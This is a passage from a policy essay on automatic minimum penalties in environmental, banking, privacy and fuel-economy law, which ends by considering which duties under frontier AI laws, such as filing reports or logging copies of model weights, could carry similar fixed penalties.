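The California law excuses violations caused by natural disasters or by other people's deliberate acts, and some that occur while a facility is following an official timetable for repairs. By 2009 staff had exempted 5,544 violations. The State Water Resources Control Board's report found that 311 of those exemptions seemed to rest on a misreading of the law or had no recorded justification. For example, some staff had excused late reports as soon as they arrived, although the law didn't allow it.

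Small, poor towns can spend the penalty on fixing their sewage plants instead of paying it to the state. By March 2009, the 2008 campaign had resolved $15.6 million in cases, and these projects accounted for $7.1 million of that. The state has since raised the population limit for this relief from 10,000 to 20,000.

The penalty for late reports caused a different problem. A company that had failed to take its samples couldn't take them later, so it could never file the report, and the penalty kept growing. The State Water Resources Control Board calculated that a company that missed four quarterly reports could owe $30,000 within about a year. Some of these companies had discharged nothing and hadn't realised that they still had to file a report.

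The legislature later softened the rule. A company that discharged nothing can now avoid the minimum by signing a statement saying so, and it faces a penalty of up to $10,000 if it knowingly lies (LegalFix, *Section 13385.1*). Some companies that file late for the first time owe $3,000 for each report instead of $3,000 for every 30 days.

### Whether California's minimum worked

Treves and colleagues used the 2008 campaign as a natural experiment because many facilities had never paid a penalty before and learned from it that the threat was real. One of the researchers works on enforcing the penalties for the state board.

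After 2008, private companies filed far fewer late reports. Late reports from city sewage plants didn't fall in the same way, but those plants had mostly filed on time already. The records didn't allow a comparison with late filing in other states, so something else might have contributed to the drop among private companies.

The researchers could make a better comparison for pollution itself. They weighted data from 33 other states to resemble California before 2008, then checked whether California's city sewage plants did better than this mixture afterwards. They found no effect on ammonia, solids or organic waste. Bacteria and other pathogens seemed to fall, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.12).

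The most likely explanation is cost. Filing a report on time is cheap, but making water cleaner may require a new treatment plant. One operator told the researchers that "you can't do anything in wastewater for $3,000", and one city budgeted about $30,000 a year for fines. Paso Robles incurred nearly $1 million in penalties between 2004 and 2016. Its violations rose from about ten a year to more than 100 before it finished a $49 million upgrade. Pathogens may have been an exception because a plant can sometimes control them by replacing its chlorine controller, which is fairly cheap.

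Penalties did sometimes matter once they added up. Pismo Beach, a town of about 8,000 people, received about $375,000 in penalties between 2000 and 2005. The fines drew press coverage and frustrated the town's officials, who paid for interim repairs while a $14 million overhaul was under way. But the $3,000 minimum hasn't changed since 2000, while prices have risen by 81%, so it has lost almost half its value.

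None of this research isolates the effect of having a minimum. Treves and colleagues measured what happened when a $3,000 penalty became much more likely. They could not study its introduction in 2000 because of gaps in the data. Vasquez's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Achieving Clean Water Goals*, used data from 2000 to 2011 and found modest decreases in violations, but it had no comparison group of facilities outside the programme. Coyne and Metzger reported an 84% fall in California's violations by September 2002, but the state records they used were later found to be missing thousands of violations. Regulators might have done equally well if they had imposed penalties just as reliably but kept their discretion over the amount.

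### Charges on measured emissions

The American acid rain programme, which Congress created in 1990, attached an automatic penalty to a much better measurement. Each year a power plant had to hold one allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide it emitted, and plants could buy and sell allowances. Under section 411 of the Clean Air Act, a plant that fell short owed

(tons emitted − allowances held) × $2,000

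with the $2,000 rising each year with inflation. A plant that emitted 10,050 tons and held 10,000 allowances would therefore owe $100,000 at the original rate. It also lost 50 allowances from a later year, so it couldn't pay its way out of the limit. The money was due "without demand", which meant that the EPA didn't have to bring a case first.

Most coal-fired plants had monitors in their chimneys that took a reading at least every 15 minutes. If a monitor broke down, the plant had to fill the gap with substitute figures. These generally became less favourable to the plant as it missed more data, so a company gained little by switching the monitor off. The penalty depended only on the number of excess tons, so it rose automatically with the size of the violation, and nobody had to decide whether the plant had tried hard enough.

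Nearly every plant complied. Allowances usually cost a few hundred dollars or less in the programme's first decade, so buying one was far cheaper than paying the penalty. Sulphur dioxide emissions from the plants fell from about 15.7 million tons in 1990 to about 5 million in 2010. The limit on allowances, cheaper low-sulphur coal and other pollution rules contributed to this fall, as well as the penalty.

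The EU's emissions trading system has a similar charge. Since 2008, a company has owed €100, now adjusted for inflation, for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits without an allowance, and it must still hand over the missing allowance. Most installations calculate their emissions from the fuel and materials they use, and an independent verifier checks the yearly report. So emissions don't have to be measured continuously, as long as everyone accepts how they are calculated.

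The EU's Court of Justice has enforced the automatic penalty strictly but limited when it applies. In 2013 it held that national judges could not reduce the penalty for Billerud, a Swedish paper company that had enough allowances to cover its emissions but failed to hand them over on time because of an internal administrative error. In 2015 it held that the penalty did not apply to Nordzucker, a German sugar producer that had handed over enough allowances for the emissions in its verified report, even though officials later found that the report had left some out. Member states could punish the faulty report under their own rules, which allow them to consider the company's conduct.

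So the automatic charge is based on a number that a verifier has accepted. Deciding whether that number was right is a separate step that requires more judgment.

### When automatic penalties become unpopular

Better measurement can make a penalty much more certain, and people may then object to it. *Man vs. Machine* (Browne, Gazze and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on water rules in Fresno, California, where smart meters could show when households used water at forbidden times. The researchers randomly varied the size of the fine and whether inspectors or meters detected violations.

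Automated detection raised the share of households punished from 0.1% to 14% and cut violations by 17%. Higher fines had little effect. But customer complaints rose more than elevenfold, and the city, which had tolerated the rules when hardly anyone was punished for breaking them, cancelled automated enforcement.

The American fuel-economy penalty lasted much longer before politicians removed its force. Under a 1975 law, a carmaker whose fleet missed the standard owed $5 for every tenth of a mile per gallon, multiplied by the number of vehicles. The rate had risen to $17 by 2025. At that rate, a company that sold a million cars and missed the standard by two miles per gallon would owe

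20 × $17 × 1,000,000 = $340 million

if it had no credits to offset the shortfall. Regulators had a measured result and a fixed formula, and some makers of luxury cars treated the penalty as a cost of doing business.

In July 2025 Congress set the penalty rate to zero as part of a large budget law. The standards stayed in force, but carmakers that missed them no longer owed a penalty. A formula keeps a lenient official from lowering a penalty, but the legislature that wrote the formula can still change it, and changing one number may attract less attention than repealing the duty.

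### Capital triggers for banks

Congress has also tried to remove regulators' discretion over when to act. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators often let failing institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, which increased the eventual losses. A 1991 law introduced "prompt corrective action", a set of mandatory steps that depend on a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses.

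A bank that becomes undercapitalised must submit a plan to restore its capital, and regulators must restrict its growth. If its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators generally have 90 days to put it into receivership or conservatorship, unless they and the deposit insurer agree that another course would better limit losses. Like minimum penalties, these steps are meant to stop officials from doing nothing when a company fails to meet a legal requirement, although they aren't fines.

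The rules did not prevent heavy losses after 2008. GAO reviewed them in 2011 and found that every bank that had gone through the process because of low capital and then failed had cost the deposit insurance fund money. Capital gave a late warning because a bank's reported capital falls only when it recognises its losses, which can be long after its loans have started to go bad. GAO recommended that regulators consider earlier triggers, such as signs of risky lending.

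Officials could also distort the capital figures that determined which restrictions applied. In May 2008 a regional official at the Office of Thrift Supervision let IndyMac, a Californian mortgage lender, record an $18 million capital injection as though it had arrived by the end of March. This kept the lender in the top capital category on paper and spared it some restrictions. IndyMac failed that July, and the Treasury's inspector general later criticised the backdating.

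Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised shortly before it failed in March 2023, because the capital rules let it leave out about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity. Those losses were nearly as large as its entire equity. The trigger, though exact, did not measure the danger the bank faced.

### Fingerprint scans in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets people sue companies that collect data such as fingerprints or face scans without written consent. It sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or the person's actual losses if those are greater. In 2019 the state's supreme court held that people could sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself.

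The law influenced some companies. Sony, for example, didn't sell its face-recognising robot dog in Illinois. But the amount at stake depended on how courts counted violations. An employee of White Castle, a hamburger chain, sued because staff had to scan their fingerprints to use company computers. In 2023 the court held that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that claims from as many as 9,500 employees could exceed $17 billion.

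The court added that judges could award less, and it asked the legislature to clarify its intent. In a similar earlier case against the railway company BNSF, a jury found 45,600 reckless or intentional violations, and the judge multiplied that number by $5,000 to reach $228 million. He later threw out the award after concluding that damages were discretionary, and the company settled for $75 million.

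In August 2024 Illinois amended the law so that a person can recover only once when a company repeatedly collects the same data in the same way. For 9,500 employees, that means $9.5 million for negligent collection or $47.5 million for reckless collection. The legislature kept the amount per violation and changed only how to count violations, which reduced the possible total in White Castle's example by more than 99%.

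### What regulators do with discretion

Regulators can also use discretion well, and the best experimental evidence comes from factory inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator also had to assign the extra visits at random. J-PAL, the research centre involved, gives the sample as 960 industrial plants in its summary of the same title.

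Doubling inspections improved compliance only slightly. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be dirtiest. These might receive ten visits a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. Duflo and colleagues used a model built from these results to estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

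The experiment was about where to send inspectors, which a minimum penalty doesn't dictate. The result still counts against minimums that take up staff time. In Los Angeles, regulators spent months processing routine violations when they might otherwise have worked on the worst polluters. But Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator in their experiment knew little about how much each plant polluted, so better measurement would have helped it choose which plants to inspect.

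In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) studied escalating penalties under the US Clean Air Act. The EPA can label a repeat offender a "high priority violator", which brings more inspections and larger fines. This gives plants a reason to fix their equipment, either to avoid the label or to have it removed. The economists estimate that replacing this approach with constant fines would raise pollution damage by 164%. A flat minimum penalty would lose much of that benefit if regulators treated it as the standard fine, but a legislature could also write escalation into the minimum, as New Jersey did with its $5,000 penalty for significant noncompliers.

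However, *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings* (Shimshack and Ward, 2018) found that one more sanction under the Clean Water Act deterred ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at companies that seldom broke the rules as when they aimed it at frequent violators. The main reason is that a threat against companies that usually comply takes little effort to maintain, because regulators rarely have to carry it out. This favours a credible penalty for first offences, which a minimum can provide.

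Kang and Silveira's *Understanding Disparities in Punishment* (2021) comes closest to measuring the effect of taking away regulators' discretion. It models how California's water boards penalised city sewage plants between 2000 and 2014, then simulates stricter rules for setting penalties. If the boards had to use the same penalty schedule for every plant, average violations would fall by about 6%, but the plants whose pollution mattered most would violate more. If the boards had to charge a set amount per violation, they would need 10% more in total penalties to get the same compliance as with full discretion.

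A 10% increase is fairly small, and a true minimum should cause a smaller one because it leaves officials free to go higher. The benefit of discretion also depends on who has it. In another of Kang and Silveira's simulations, the boards cared a great deal about clean water and found it easy to impose penalties. Violations fell by half and total penalties rose by 77%. A legislature that suspects its enforcers of being too lenient could reasonably accept some loss of flexibility.

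One California law sets a minimum penalty but lets officials charge less if they explain why in writing. Industrial sites that fail to register their storm-water discharges must pay at least $5,000 for each year of noncompliance, unless the regional board "makes express findings setting forth the reasons" for a lower penalty, according to Public.Law's *Water Code section 13399.33*.

### Which AI duties resemble a measured emission

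Among water-pollution violations, filing a monitoring report late most resembles a violation of the frontier AI laws. The state can easily establish the breach because it knows when the report was due and whether it arrived. The table sorts the main AI duties by how easily someone could establish a breach in this way.

| Duty | What the state would compare | Who could notice a breach | Closest example |
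|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework, or a report with a new model | The developer's website and the due date | Anyone | A missed monitoring report |
| Send the state a regular summary of risks from in-house use | The filing and the agreed schedule | The state | A missed monitoring report |
| Report a critical safety incident within 72 hours | The time of the report and the time the developer had reason to believe the incident had happened | Mostly the developer, unless the incident becomes public | A spill that no meter recorded |
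| Follow the published framework | The developer's conduct and its promises | Staff and auditors, if the promises are exact | A permit, which may be clear or ambiguous |
| Make no materially misleading statement | The statement and the developer's internal records | Staff and investigators | A false emissions report |
| Assess catastrophic risk adequately (EU) | The assessment and an expert's view of what it should contain | Experts with access to the model | A bank's estimate of its future losses |

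A minimum penalty best suits the first two duties. They take little effort to carry out, and late filing is the problem that seems to have improved in California. Ten developers that each sent four summaries a year would produce only 40 filings, so even a tiny state staff should be able to avoid a backlog like California's. Deciding when a modified model needs a new report would still take some judgment.

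A company could respond to such a penalty by filing an almost empty document on time. To address this, a legislature could adapt New Jersey's charge for each omitted pollutant. It could list the facts that every filing must contain, such as the date of each test and the name of any outside tester, and set a small minimum penalty for each one left out. A clerk could check the filing against the list but couldn't tell whether the tests were any good.

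If a summary would reveal a danger serious enough to delay a profitable release, the developer might gladly pay a few thousand dollars to file it a month late. The minimum penalty would therefore have to grow over time, but the legislature would need to avoid California's error of charging a company indefinitely for a report it can no longer produce.

Late incident reporting is harder to measure, because the state usually can't see the event that triggers the deadline. A minimum penalty for late reports would punish developers that eventually reported an incident but miss those that never reported it.

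Some safety measures could be recorded automatically, as a chimney monitor records emissions. For the two-person rule for copying model weights, a computer can log each copy and each approval, and anyone with the log can count the violations, which are copies with only one approval. The developer would control the log, as a power plant controls its monitor, so outsiders would have to check that it worked. The law could also adapt the acid rain programme's treatment of missing data by counting every gap in the log as an unapproved copy, so that a developer would gain nothing by turning the log off.

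An inadequate risk assessment has no such unit. Suppose a developer spends two weeks testing whether its model can help with biological weapons and finds little danger. An outside expert thinks that better prompts and another month would have revealed more. The state could count the days or testers, but neither measures how thorough the testing was. A fixed minimum penalty for "inadequate" testing would apply only if a judge accepted the expert's opinion.

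California officials dropped some water-pollution charges because the permits were ambiguous, even though they covered substances that a laboratory can measure. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's minimum daily penalty for failing to "participate" in testing could have the same problem.
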